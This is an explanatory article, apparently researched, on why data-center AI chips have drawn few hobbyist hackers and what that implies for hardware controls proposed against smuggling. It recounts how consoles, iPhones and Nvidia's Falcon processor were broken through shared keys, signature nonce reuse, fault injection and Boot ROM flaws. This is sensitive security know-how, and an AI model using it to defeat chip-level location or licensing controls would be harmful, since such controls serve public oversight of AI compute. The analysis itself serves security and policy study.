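# Why Data-Center AI Chips Have Had Few Hobbyist Hackers, and What That Means for Their Security

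## What is a hobbyist hacking community, and why does it matter for AI chips?

A hobbyist hacking community is a group of people, mostly unpaid, who study a device openly and share documents, tools and results that others can repeat. Game consoles and smartphones have long had such communities. Data-center accelerators, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 or Google's TPU, are processors built for AI and scientific computing. They went for years without a comparable community. This gap matters more now because US lawmakers and researchers want to build government controls into these chips, and those controls are useful only to the extent that they resist attacks by whoever holds the chip.

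Console makers sell tens of millions of machines for a few hundred dollars each, and buyers can do anything to them at home. A data-center AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and normally runs in a guarded hall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023. Even buyers with enough money can't always get one. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that demand still exceeded supply in late November 2026, and that Nvidia was asking neoclouds (cloud companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power) for lists of their customers before allocating any chips. Resale can push prices far higher. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds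 by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, November 2026) gives a $2.8 million markup as the reason some buyers would risk breaking Nvidia's limits on Chinese business, though that sum presumably refers to whole systems or batches rather than a single processor.

### Five marks of a community

Since "community" is a loose word, it helps to have marks that an outsider can check and date:

1. Members write down how the device works, in wikis or notes that anyone can read.
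2. They share tools, so the next person does not have to start from nothing.
3. They give public talks about what they found.
4. People who had no part in a finding repeat it on their own devices.
5. Newcomers keep joining, and some of them go on to find things themselves.

The clearest signs of a hobbyist community are probably that other people repeat results and that newcomers join. One gifted person can write notes, publish a tool and give a talk, but the work will still stop when that person gets bored or takes a job. Strangers who repeat a result also check it and tend to notice what the discoverer missed.

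Piracy businesses, academic laboratories and state agencies also break chips. A piracy business sells a way around a lock and keeps its method secret, because rivals could copy a published method and the maker could fix the flaw. An academic laboratory publishes its findings, which can be very good, but its members are salaried and work toward a paper. They often move to another target once the paper is out, and nobody there has to keep the tool working on next year's model. A state agency may know more about a chip's flaws than anyone else, but it has good reason to keep quiet. Hobbyists and academics both do white-hat research, which means looking for flaws in order to have them fixed or made known, and companies pay for it.

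The lack of a hobbyist community is a sign that few people have tried to break these chips in public. It isn't direct evidence of whether anyone has broken one. Even the first point needs qualifying, because an open community did form in 2026 around a cheap mining card that uses the same die (piece of silicon) as the A100.

### How a chip protects a restriction

Chipmakers already restrict what owners can do with their chips. Feature locks keep owners from using functions the hardware physically supports, and a chipmaker can sell one die design as several products by disabling different parts in each. A government control would rely on much the same mechanisms.

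That machinery begins with the root of trust, the small part of a chip on which all its other security checks depend. In Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip from which its accelerators descend), the root is a program in read-only memory called the Boot ROM. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how the rest follows from it. The description covers the Ampere generation, to which the A100 belongs, and earlier ones, though its writers expect most of it to hold for later designs. The procedure is a form of secure boot, a start-up process in which a chip runs only code signed by its maker:

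1. The host computer passes a piece of code to a small control processor inside the GPU.
2. The Boot ROM checks the code's signature. Only someone with the maker's secret key can produce a valid signature, and changing the code makes the signature invalid.
3. If the check succeeds, the code runs at the highest privilege level, with access to nearly everything on the chip.
4. That code then checks and starts the less privileged software that manages the GPU from then on.

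The owner's host computer can supply the top-level code, but it cannot skip a step and normally cannot load the lower layers itself. Only top-level code can do certain jobs, such as setting up a write-protected region of memory.

The owner therefore cannot remove a restriction in any of these layers, because they cannot install code without it. The same chain makes a flaw near the root very serious. If the Boot ROM accepts a forged program, the forger controls every later check, and an update generally cannot fix the flaw because the Boot ROM cannot be rewritten. The maker can fix it in new chips, but the chips already sold generally keep it.

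A fuse is a one-time switch on the chip that permanently records a setting. Makers use fuses to disable part of a die, close a debugging port, or record the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. This last use prevents an owner from going back to a version with a known security flaw.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs, which lets people outside the data center check it too. Nvidia described its version in a May 2026 post on Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-center chips. A program on the server, called the agent, collects measurements from the running GPU, which are signed using certificates on the chip. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia produced when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.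 Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, but the signature depends on the root of trust in the silicon, which they can't test by reading that code.

Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip, for instance through its power supply, so that it makes a mistake in a security check. It can work even when the code has no bugs, but the attacker usually needs the chip on a workbench.

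That last condition is why guarded data centers matter so much. A cloud customer who rents an H100 by the hour can attack it through software but never touches the board, whereas a smuggler has the board in hand. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that makers do not typically design commercial mechanisms of this kind to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

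### The controls on the table

Policy writers call the proposed controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip to report on or restrict its use for a policy purpose. The main aim is to counter smuggling. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

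Location checks are the closest to being used. In the version that CNAS outlines, a server in a known place sends the chip a short signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer, provided that the reply really comes from that chip. That condition depends on the root of trust, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply on its behalf from somewhere else. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*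 (2026). That is usually accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in.

Usage reports would go further. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that give outsiders trustworthy figures on how much computing a training run used, or how many accelerators the chips' owner has connected, without exposing the developer's code or data. A related idea would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run many small jobs but not train a frontier model.

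Licences are the strictest proposal. In what CNAS calls offline licensing, a chip needs a valid licence to operate and uses it up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. CNAS also sees a security benefit, since owners who must keep renewing would have to install fixes. But owners have far more reason to attack a licence than a location check, because defeating the licence gives them a working accelerator, whereas defeating the check only falsifies the chip's reported location.

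US law did not require any of this in early December 2026, though Congress was close to requiring the mildest part. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' location or monitor their inventory. In July 2026, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach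 the measures. Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

The Act might not add anything new to the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, lists three tracking methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (statements from the firm, not output from a chip), and location signals from the chips. Only the signals would give a hardware hacker something to attack. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that of course they could track the chips.

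Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own initiative. In a December 2025 post, it previewed optional monitoring software that customers would install themselves and that could read data but change nothing. It also said in the post that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, by then named Fleet Intelligence, so that these companies can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

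Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, only about as many as it takes to train a single frontier model, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100s. Its attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of H100s, which belong to the previous generation, Hopper, get the monitoring without the signed proof.

### The argument to test

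CNAS offers the iPhone as an example of this kind of mechanism at work in a commercial product: its hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the phone. Hobbyists spent years attacking exactly that restriction, and Apple had years to respond. Nothing similar stands behind the accelerators, and from that difference one can build an argument about their security:

1. Data-center accelerators are so expensive and scarce that hobbyists stay away from them.
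2. Because hobbyists stay away, flaws in these chips go unfound in public.
3. So the controls that would rest on these chips are less tested than their clean record suggests.

Each step could be wrong independently of the others. Hobbyists might stay away for a reason other than price, such as having no use for what unlocking the chips would give them, in which case cheaper chips would not attract them. Paid testers and academics might find and publish the flaws without hobbyists' help, or the flaws might turn up in cheaper products that share the same design.

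The third step depends on how strongly a clean record suggests that a chip is sound. Suppose a chip either has a serious flaw or has none, and let *q* be the chance that a flaw, if there is one, would have become public by now. A sound chip always has a clean record, and a flawed chip has one with probability 1 − *q*, so a clean record multiplies the odds that the chip is sound by 1/(1 − *q*). For a console that thousands of people have attacked for years, *q* might be 0.9, and a clean record would multiply the odds by 10. For an accelerator that hardly anyone outside the industry has physically examined, *q* might be 0.1, and a clean record would multiply the odds by only about 1.1. Both values are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q* for any of these chips.

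## What did hobbyists find in consoles and phones, and what did the makers learn?

The value of 0.9 for a heavily attacked console was only an illustration, but the history of consoles and phones shows what makes *q* rise. Hobbyists broke several well-known devices within about a year of launch. But they missed a flaw in the iPhone's start-up code for about eight years, and they left the PlayStation 3 almost alone for three years, until Sony gave them a reason to attack it.

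### The first Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox in November 2001. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005) describes the console as a PC with an Intel processor, Nvidia graphics and a stripped-down Windows 2000, and says Microsoft wanted it ready in under two years. It was an obvious target because it was cheap and its owners couldn't use it as a PC. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group that wanted to run the free operating system Linux on the console.

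Andrew Huang, an MIT doctoral student who goes by bunnie, kept a running log of his attempt, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*. About six months before the console's launch, he and other students had asked a visiting Microsoft speaker whether the company planned to make it hard to run Linux on the machine. The speaker looked surprised. Huang later learned that he was J Allard, a senior figure on the Xbox project.

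Microsoft's security design for the Xbox was fairly clever. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) explains that the console started from a tiny block of secret code hidden inside one of its support chips. That code decrypted and checked the next program. Huang spent a good deal of time on a decoy version stored in an ordinary memory chip. The weakness was that every Xbox contained the same secret, which travelled unencrypted between two chips over a connection the designers assumed was too fast for anyone to read.

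Commercial equipment for reading the Xbox's security key cost upward of $25,000. Huang made his own in three weeks of spare time, for about $50 a board. All the consoles shared the same key, so he had to open only one. Microsoft seems to have known before he published. The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* mentions what appeared to be discussions with Microsoft and with lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It isn't clear what Microsoft learned at that stage, or how early.

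Huang's memo ends by advising Microsoft to trust no internal connection and to replace the shared secret with a digital signature. A console that checks signatures needs to store only the public half of a key, which an attacker can't use to forge signatures. He also pointed out that Microsoft had left test points on the circuit board to speed up manufacturing, and that anyone could use them to reprogram the console.

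The Xbox 360 followed in 2005, and its design addressed many of these points. Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) compared the consoles of that generation in *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. They said that every console after the first Xbox kept its hidden start-up code inside the main processor. The 360 also had separate keys for each console, signature checks from start-up onward, encrypted memory, and fuses to stop owners from going back to older software. Huang's memo had argued for some of these measures three years earlier, though Microsoft might well have chosen the same ones without him.

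### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in late 2006 with an official feature, OtherOS, that let owners install Linux. For about three years hardly anyone seriously attacked the console. A member of fail0verflow, the team behind the 2010 talk, wrote on Slashdot (2010) that about ten months earlier people had known basically nothing about how the console worked, because those who could have found out were happy with Linux.

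Sony then removed Linux support in two steps. In 2009 it released a slimmer model without OtherOS and gave cost as the reason. fail0verflow dismissed this explanation because Linux turned out to run on the new model without large changes. Early in 2010 George Hotz, already famous for hacking iPhones, used fault injection to get past the PS3's hypervisor, the software layer that controls what all other software may do. Bushing and colleagues call this an academic hack, since it needed awkward hardware, worked unreliably, and gave people code they did not know what to do with. Sony nevertheless responded by removing Linux from the consoles it had already sold, which annoyed the people best able to retaliate.

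A commercial device for running unauthorised code appeared later that year, and clones soon followed. On 29 December 2010, fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a basic mistake in its digital signatures. The signing method requires a new random number for each signature, but Sony had reused one. Anyone with two such signatures could calculate Sony's secret key. Hotz published the console's root key a few days later. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) explains that anyone with this key could sign a program so that the console accepted it as Sony's own.

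GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the PS3 resisted hackers for four years, far longer than most consoles. Steil, who appeared as a guest in the talk, preferred to count from when Sony closed the system to Linux. By that measure, the PS3 lasted 12 months, about the same as the Xbox 360.

The PS3 is the closest thing to an experiment in this history. Its locks stayed much the same, but hackers' motive to break them changed, and they succeeded within about a year. In 2009 the console had a clean record after nearly three years on the market, but this was weak evidence of its security because almost none of the skilled people among its tens of millions of owners were looking for flaws (*q* was small).

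The hackers' story calls for some caution because it blamed Sony, and they enjoyed telling it. The Escapist reports only as the group's claim that the console had seemed hack-proof only because nobody was trying. Steil also left open whether piracy or the wish to run one's own software drove the first break. Still, the account of how little anyone knew in early 2010 comes from someone who was there and had to start from nothing.

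### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1. By January 2018, according to GISTRE, fail0verflow had posted a video of a successful attack on the start-up process while keeping the method private. In April, Kate Temkin of ReSwitched, another group of Switch hackers, published a flaw she had found. TechCrunch later corrected its report to say that fail0verflow had publicly noted the flaw first and that Temkin and others had found it independently. Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about.

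The flaw was a coding mistake in the Boot ROM. Temkin writes in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that it compromised the chip's entire root of trust and exposed secrets stored in its fuses, whatever software the device ran. People who wanted to run their own programs on a games console had therefore found a flaw that affected a whole family of Nvidia processors, the Tegra chips, which were also used in products beyond Nintendo's. Some Switch hackers went on to study the security processor that Nvidia also builds into its GPUs.

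Temkin had told Nvidia and Nintendo about the flaw before she told the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure, which gives the maker time to prepare a fix. According to Security Affairs, she accepted no reward. The warning could not help consoles already sold. In a passage reprinted by Kotaku Australia, Temkin explained that the factory can make small corrections to this Boot ROM, but nobody can correct it after the device leaves. She defended this restriction because an attacker with a good enough exploit could also use any ability the maker had to rewrite a sold console's start-up code.

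### The iPhone

CNAS offered the iPhone as a working example of hardware that enforces its maker's rules. Breaking those rules is called jailbreaking. Steil's table of devices in *Playstation 3 Hacking* dates the first break to one month after the iPhone's 2007 launch. He lists the motives as homebrew, meaning software that owners write for themselves, and use of the phone in other countries. He lists lost revenue from phones tied to one network as a side effect.

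When hobbyists found a hole in the iPhone's ordinary software, Apple could close it with an update, and they then had to find another. A hole in the Boot ROM was much more useful to them because no update could remove it. On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released an exploit for such a hole, called checkm8. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) describes it as the first public Boot ROM exploit since one for the iPhone 4 in 2010. It affected hundreds of millions of devices, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X.

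Some early coverage overstated the danger. Malwarebytes corrected its article *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) the same day, after speaking to axi0mX, to say that the exploit does not alter the Boot ROM and cannot be used over the internet. Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* notes, from an interview with axi0mX, that the exploit also has to be run again each time the phone starts. These limits are more reassuring to someone worried about a remote attacker than to Apple, because an owner who wants to get around Apple's rules has physical access to the phone.

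Checkm8 is instructive mainly because nobody published the flaw for nearly eight years after the iPhone 4S shipped with it in October 2011, even though the iPhone was one of the most closely studied consumer products in the world. Somebody may have known earlier and kept quiet. Apple may have known, since the chip it introduced in 2018 doesn't have the flaw, though a routine redesign could have removed it by accident. Either way, anyone who concluded from the public record in 2018 that these phones had sound Boot ROMs would have been wrong about all of them.

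### How the work was divided

First-hand accounts of console and phone hacks describe work by many people, though news reports tend to credit one hacker or team. The jobs fall roughly into getting the code out of the device, working out what it does, documenting the findings, turning them into tools, and testing those tools on many units.

Huang's strength was hardware, so he relied on someone called Roastbeef to help take apart and explain the Xbox's code. People on web forums suggested ways to get at the hidden block, though some of their theories were wrong. To test one theory, that Microsoft had encrypted the memory contents of each console differently, Huang read out two consoles and found the contents identical. He also left his own mistakes in the log, including a long analysis that he marked in capitals as bogus because it was based on the decoy. These records could save the next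 person from repeating the same work.

While Huang was finishing his memo, a member of an Xbox hacking forum known as visor told him of a second flaw, which Huang had missed, in the step that sets up the console's chips. The flaw let an owner bypass the hidden block, the defining feature of Microsoft's design, without knowing the secret that Huang had worked to extract.

Other groups split the work in a similar way. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* describes ReSwitched as a collective that documents the console's hardware and software. ReSwitched's members also wrote replacement system software that relied on the flaw Temkin found. On Nintendo's Wii, the people who later formed part of fail0verflow wrote the Homebrew Channel, a program for starting unofficial software. Only a handful of people found the flaws, but by the end of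 2010 the Homebrew Channel had a million users, a little over 1% of the console's buyers.

Hobbyists sometimes broke those machines. Bushing and colleagues say that the Wii's fragility gave them more trouble than its protection, because it was easy to ruin a console by accident and there was no way to repair it. They put much of their effort into a tool that could restore broken consoles. Switch hackers who released their own code warned that bad software could easily destroy the hardware, and admitted that they had already temporarily damaged a screen. Huang dissolved the packaging of three Xbox chips to look at the silicon, and considered sacrificing a Nintendo GameCube out of curiosity. Breaking hardware is a normal part of this work, and it is far easier to accept when a replacement costs a few hundred dollars.

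Newcomers learned from earlier hackers' work. Huang turned his notes into a book, *Hacking the Xbox*, with tutorials and interviews, and later released it free online. Under the announcement, bunnie studios' *Releasing free PDF of “Hacking the Xbox” in honor of Aaron Swartz*, one reader wrote that the book had sparked an interest in computer engineering.

### The Xbox One, which held

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware protections for more than 12 years. It sold by the million for a few hundred dollars, and both of its predecessors had attracted capable hackers, so a low price and large sales are not enough to ensure that a console is hacked quickly.

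Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, began working in 2011 with the company's hardware team and the chipmaker AMD to prevent cheating and piracy on the Xbox (Microsoft, *Tony Chen*). In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) began by noting that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. The Xbox One had by then gone nearly six years without that happening.

Part of Microsoft's explanation, reflected in the title of Chen's talk, is that his team designed for an attacker who owns the console and can do anything to the circuit board. CNAS says makers of commercial chips do not usually plan for that situation. The design also assumes that some defences will fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the conference talk on the hack that eventually broke the console, describes several layers of software, each with its own protection and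 tied to keys that change between versions. Breaking one version therefore does not let a hacker decrypt or run the next. Only the Boot ROM is outside this scheme, and Microsoft kept it very small and hardened it heavily.

Hackers also had less motive to break into the Xbox One, because anyone can register one as a development machine and run homemade software on it with Microsoft's permission. This gave people something close to the Linux access discussed in *Playstation 3 Hacking*. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls a Microsoft developer calling this a deliberate deterrent, meant to separate people who wanted to write software from people who wanted free games. Another commenter on Hacker News adds that pirates and cheats could use a PC instead. These are second-hand recollections and opinions, but they fit what happened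 to Sony.

The console's clean record was evidence of good security if the design kept people out, but if few people wanted to get in, it was no better evidence than the PS3's had been in 2009.

In March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen showed that fault injection through the power supply of the Xbox One's chip could defeat its Boot ROM. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The work took a determined specialist. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) explains that Gaasedelen had to develop new instruments to see what was happening inside the chip, and that the attack works only if two precisely timed disturbances both succeed. The reward was also limited. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the exploit applies only to the original 2013 console and is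 impractical for wide use, though it is useful for studying and preserving the software.

So the design probably deserves much of the credit. Someone did eventually try hard, and he broke into one early model by a difficult route. Low motive may still explain why that didn't happen until 2026. A commenter in the Hacker News thread argues that later versions of the chip have had stronger protection against this kind of attack for years. The commenter also says that nobody has investigated the current generation of Xbox, so its clean record doesn't prove much yet.

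### How long the locks lasted

| Device | Launch to public break | Who broke it, and why | Kind of flaw | Maker told first? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox (2001) | About 6 months | Andrew Huang, out of curiosity and to help people run Linux | One secret shared by all consoles, sent unencrypted between chips | Apparently | Xbox 360 had separate keys for each console and encrypted memory |
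| PlayStation 3 (2006) | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony began dropping Linux | fail0verflow, in response to the loss of Linux | Faulty signatures that revealed the secret key | No report of it | Unclear |
| iPhone 4S to X (from 2011) | Nearly 8 years for the Boot ROM | axi0mX, opening the way to jailbreaks | Mistake in the Boot ROM | No report of it | Chips from 2018 on are not affected |
| Xbox One (2013) | Over 12 years | Markus Gaasedelen, as security research | Fault injection against the Boot ROM | No report of it | Later models reportedly had stronger protection already |
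| Switch (2017) | 10 months to a demonstration, 13 to publication | fail0verflow and ReSwitched, to run their own software | Mistake in the Boot ROM | Yes, by ReSwitched | Only newly made consoles could get a fix |

How long a device lasted depends heavily on what counts as a break. Steil's table and GamesIndustry.biz both give the Wii one month. Bushing and colleagues, who did much of the work, say that chips for playing pirated discs appeared almost immediately but that the console was fully broken only after a year. The iPhone lasted one month if any jailbreak counts, but eight years if only a break of the Boot ROM in one run of models counts. For a government control on an accelerator, the time to break the Boot ROM would usually matter more, since all the later checks depend on it.

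Steil's table covers more devices than this one and shows a similar pattern in how quickly they were broken. The Apple TV took two weeks, Sony's PSP two months, the Nintendo DS six months and the Xbox 360 12 months. He saw a fairly clear correlation between the quality of a device's security and the time it took to break. He also concluded that almost every break began with people who wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and that piracy was a side effect. Steil had worked on one of these projects, and he conceded in the talk that correlation is not causation.

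All of these lists are biased samples of locked devices, because they include only devices that somebody found interesting enough to attack and write about. Attackers who fail usually publish nothing. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how long a successful attack took, but not of how often attacks succeed.

Leaving out unbroken devices also distorts the averages. In 2025 the table would have had no row for the Xbox One, and the mean time to a published break would have been about 3.4 years. Adding the Xbox One raises the mean to about 5 years. Statisticians call this problem censoring. A device that has survived for *t* years should count as "longer than *t*", and omitting it makes locks look weaker than they are. The table has only five hand-picked cases, so neither average is reliable.

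### What the makers gained and lost

Hobbyists did some of the makers' security work for free. Temkin's report documented a flaw for Nvidia and Nintendo. Huang wrote Microsoft a security review with recommendations, then posted an essay on how the next Xbox might protect itself. Steil's list of 17 mistakes is dated October 2005, a month before the Xbox 360 went on sale, so it came too late for that console but in time for the Xbox One. He consistently advised console makers to support Linux or expect people to break in. Microsoft's developer mode comes close to following that advice, though Steil may not have influenced it.

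The evidence that makers learned is strongest for Microsoft, whose three consoles lasted about six months, 12 months and 12 years before they were hacked. Chen's talk also shows that the company's team had studied how earlier consoles were hacked. The evidence that makers hired hackers is much weaker. When Hotz published the PS3's root key, he added a note inviting any of the three console makers to get in touch if they wanted their next console to be secure. He seems to have been offering to work for them, but none of these accounts mentions a reply. Apple later began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws and lending some of them special research phones.

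Hacking also harmed the console makers. Piracy was the obvious loss, because a console that runs anything its owner likes will also run copied games. Cheating in online games was another, and Chen's job covered both. These accounts contain no figure for lost sales, but the repair work is a little easier to gauge. Bushing and colleagues counted nine updates to the Wii's system software over about three years and judged that eight were meant to close security holes. Nintendo had also made about 30 million of the consoles before it fixed one of the flaws the team disclosed. Sony responded to Hotz by removing Linux from the PS3, and owners sued over the removal. The transcript of fail0verflow's talk survives as an exhibit in that lawsuit.

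Whether publication did more good than harm is harder to judge for the devices that nobody could repair. It left millions of Switches and iPhones permanently open to anyone who held them, which is a fair complaint against the people who published. But the flaws were already in the chips, and silence would not have kept the Switch's flaw secret for long. Temkin said she published in the public interest, because a group called Team Xecuter had already announced a product for the console and fail0verflow had known of the same flaw since at least January.

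## How much public hacking of data-center accelerators is there?

Hobbyists have publicly broken the security of some of Nvidia's older server chips through their work on the Nintendo Switch. They defeated a small security processor in the console that Nvidia also put in its graphics cards, and official records list server products among those affected. There is much less public hacking of the chips that train today's frontier models. Several groups of skilled people do related work, but most want to run a free driver, a faster gaming card or a language model at home, and have no particular interest in the chips' security.

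### Which chips can an outsider get?

Buyers with enough money can find Nvidia's newest chips even in China, where US rules ban their sale. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. These servers normally hold eight GPUs, which works out to roughly $70,000 to $85,000 per GPU in the United States and up to about $425,000 in China.

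Hopper chips are cheaper, and at least one hobbyist has bought some. Around the end of 2025, a man in Germany paid about €7,500 in cash for a worn server containing two Hopper GPUs and rebuilt it as a desktop. The price was unusually low, and other enthusiasts wondered whether the machine was stolen.

Many more people can afford older chips. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts a used A100 at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 for a new one in 2023. The company is a reseller with an interest in promoting this market, so its figures are only a rough guide. In China, though, used A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, James reported in June 2026 in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

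AMD's Instinct accelerators are also sold second-hand. Standard Mobile Company says the MI250X, a chip from 2021, sells in volume for 30 to 40 percent of its original price. In 2025 hobbyists were buying the much older MI50 for about $90.

Google and Amazon built their TPU and Trainium chips mainly for their own use and to rent out through their clouds, so customers can run programs on the chips but don't normally get physical access to them. Huawei sells its Ascend processors mostly in China, so the people best placed to take one apart are there.

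It is harder to establish how much public research exists on these chips' firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages them. Universities have attacked some fairly recent Nvidia products. In 2026, a Toronto team defeated the memory protection on four Ampere workstation cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Such attacks are different from breaking the root of trust. None of the hobbyist projects described below broke the root of trust in a Hopper, Blackwell, Instinct, TPU, Trainium or Ascend chip, but they weren't trying to, so they don't show whether somebody else has.

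### From a free driver to the Switch

Nouveau is a free Linux driver for Nvidia graphics cards. Its developers started with almost no help from Nvidia and had to work out how the hardware behaves by experimenting on it. They published what they learned in envytools, a project that includes documentation and a disassembler, which turns a chip's machine code into readable instructions.

Part of this work concerned Falcon, a small control processor that Nvidia uses in many places inside its GPUs. Some Falcons have an extra security unit that holds secret keys. A developer known as mwk spent years probing and documenting these processors.

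Nvidia's signature checks hindered Nouveau, the free driver for Nvidia cards. In 2023, HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* described its support for anything newer than the GeForce 700 series of 2013 as poor. Nvidia has since released signed firmware that Nouveau can load on newer cards, so its developers can now get good performance without defeating the checks.

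The Switch hackers needed Nouveau's documentation because the console's Nvidia processor contains a Falcon with the security unit. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) describe first-hand how they broke it. They found a first flaw in January 2018 but then largely ignored the Falcon for months, because the Boot ROM flaw that Temkin published that April already gave them control of the console and the Falcon had nothing else they wanted.

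Nintendo changed that with an update that made Falcon check and decrypt the console's start-up software. Hackers now had to get past Falcon to reach the keys they needed. Another Falcon researcher, vbe0201, also recalls in a later explainer, *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, that nobody had cared much about the processor before the update.

Two small teams then attacked it separately, and mwk and another Nouveau developer helped one of them. The flaws they found were of three kinds:

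1. Programs that Nvidia had signed contained ordinary coding mistakes.
2. The method Falcon used to check signatures had a cryptographic weakness, which let the hackers sign their own code.
3. Falcon's Boot ROM did not properly protect the memory it was using while it checked a signature.

The third flaw was the most serious because no update could fix it. It let the hackers run their own code and have the chip treat it as whichever signed program they chose. According to hexkyz and SciresM, the flaw is in the hardware of every Falcon that has the security unit. They confirmed it on a second Falcon in the Switch, the one that manages power for the graphics processor.

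They did this without reading the Boot ROM's code, which the chip can execute but does not expose. This secrecy slowed them down, but two people still succeeded in about 300 to 400 hours of combined work during February 2019, or about two months of full-time work for one person. They also relied on years of documentation by other people.

The full account appeared in November 2021, 33 months later. The hackers had worried that Nintendo would close their route to new keys, which may be why they waited. Skilled hobbyists knew about a permanent flaw in a widely used security processor for more than two years before they explained it publicly.

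### Did the flaw reach server chips?

Nvidia published its *Security Notice* (2021) about its GPU and Tegra hardware on 19 November 2021, the same day as the hackers' account. The notice covered eight flaws in an internal microcontroller, the most serious of which is CVE-2021-23201. NIST's *CVE-2021-23201 Detail* (2021), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says a user with elevated privileges may be able to generate code that the chip accepts as valid. This closely matches what the Switch hackers described. As with checkm8, needing elevated privileges would not stop the chip's owner, who already has them.

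It isn't clear who reported the eight flaws. Nvidia keeps a public list of people it thanks for finding security problems, but it credits nobody there for these. It does credit Temkin for the Switch flaw of 2018, a Nouveau developer, Marcin Kościelnicki, for one in 2013, and, regularly, its own security staff. The shared date suggests that Nvidia knew the hackers' account was coming, but hexkyz and SciresM do not mention telling the company in advance.

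The records do list data-center products:

- *NVIDIA GPU and Tegra Hardware Microcode Injection Vulnerability* (2021), a copy of the record for the most serious flaw, names the Tesla M40, M60 and P100. These are server cards from 2015 and 2016.
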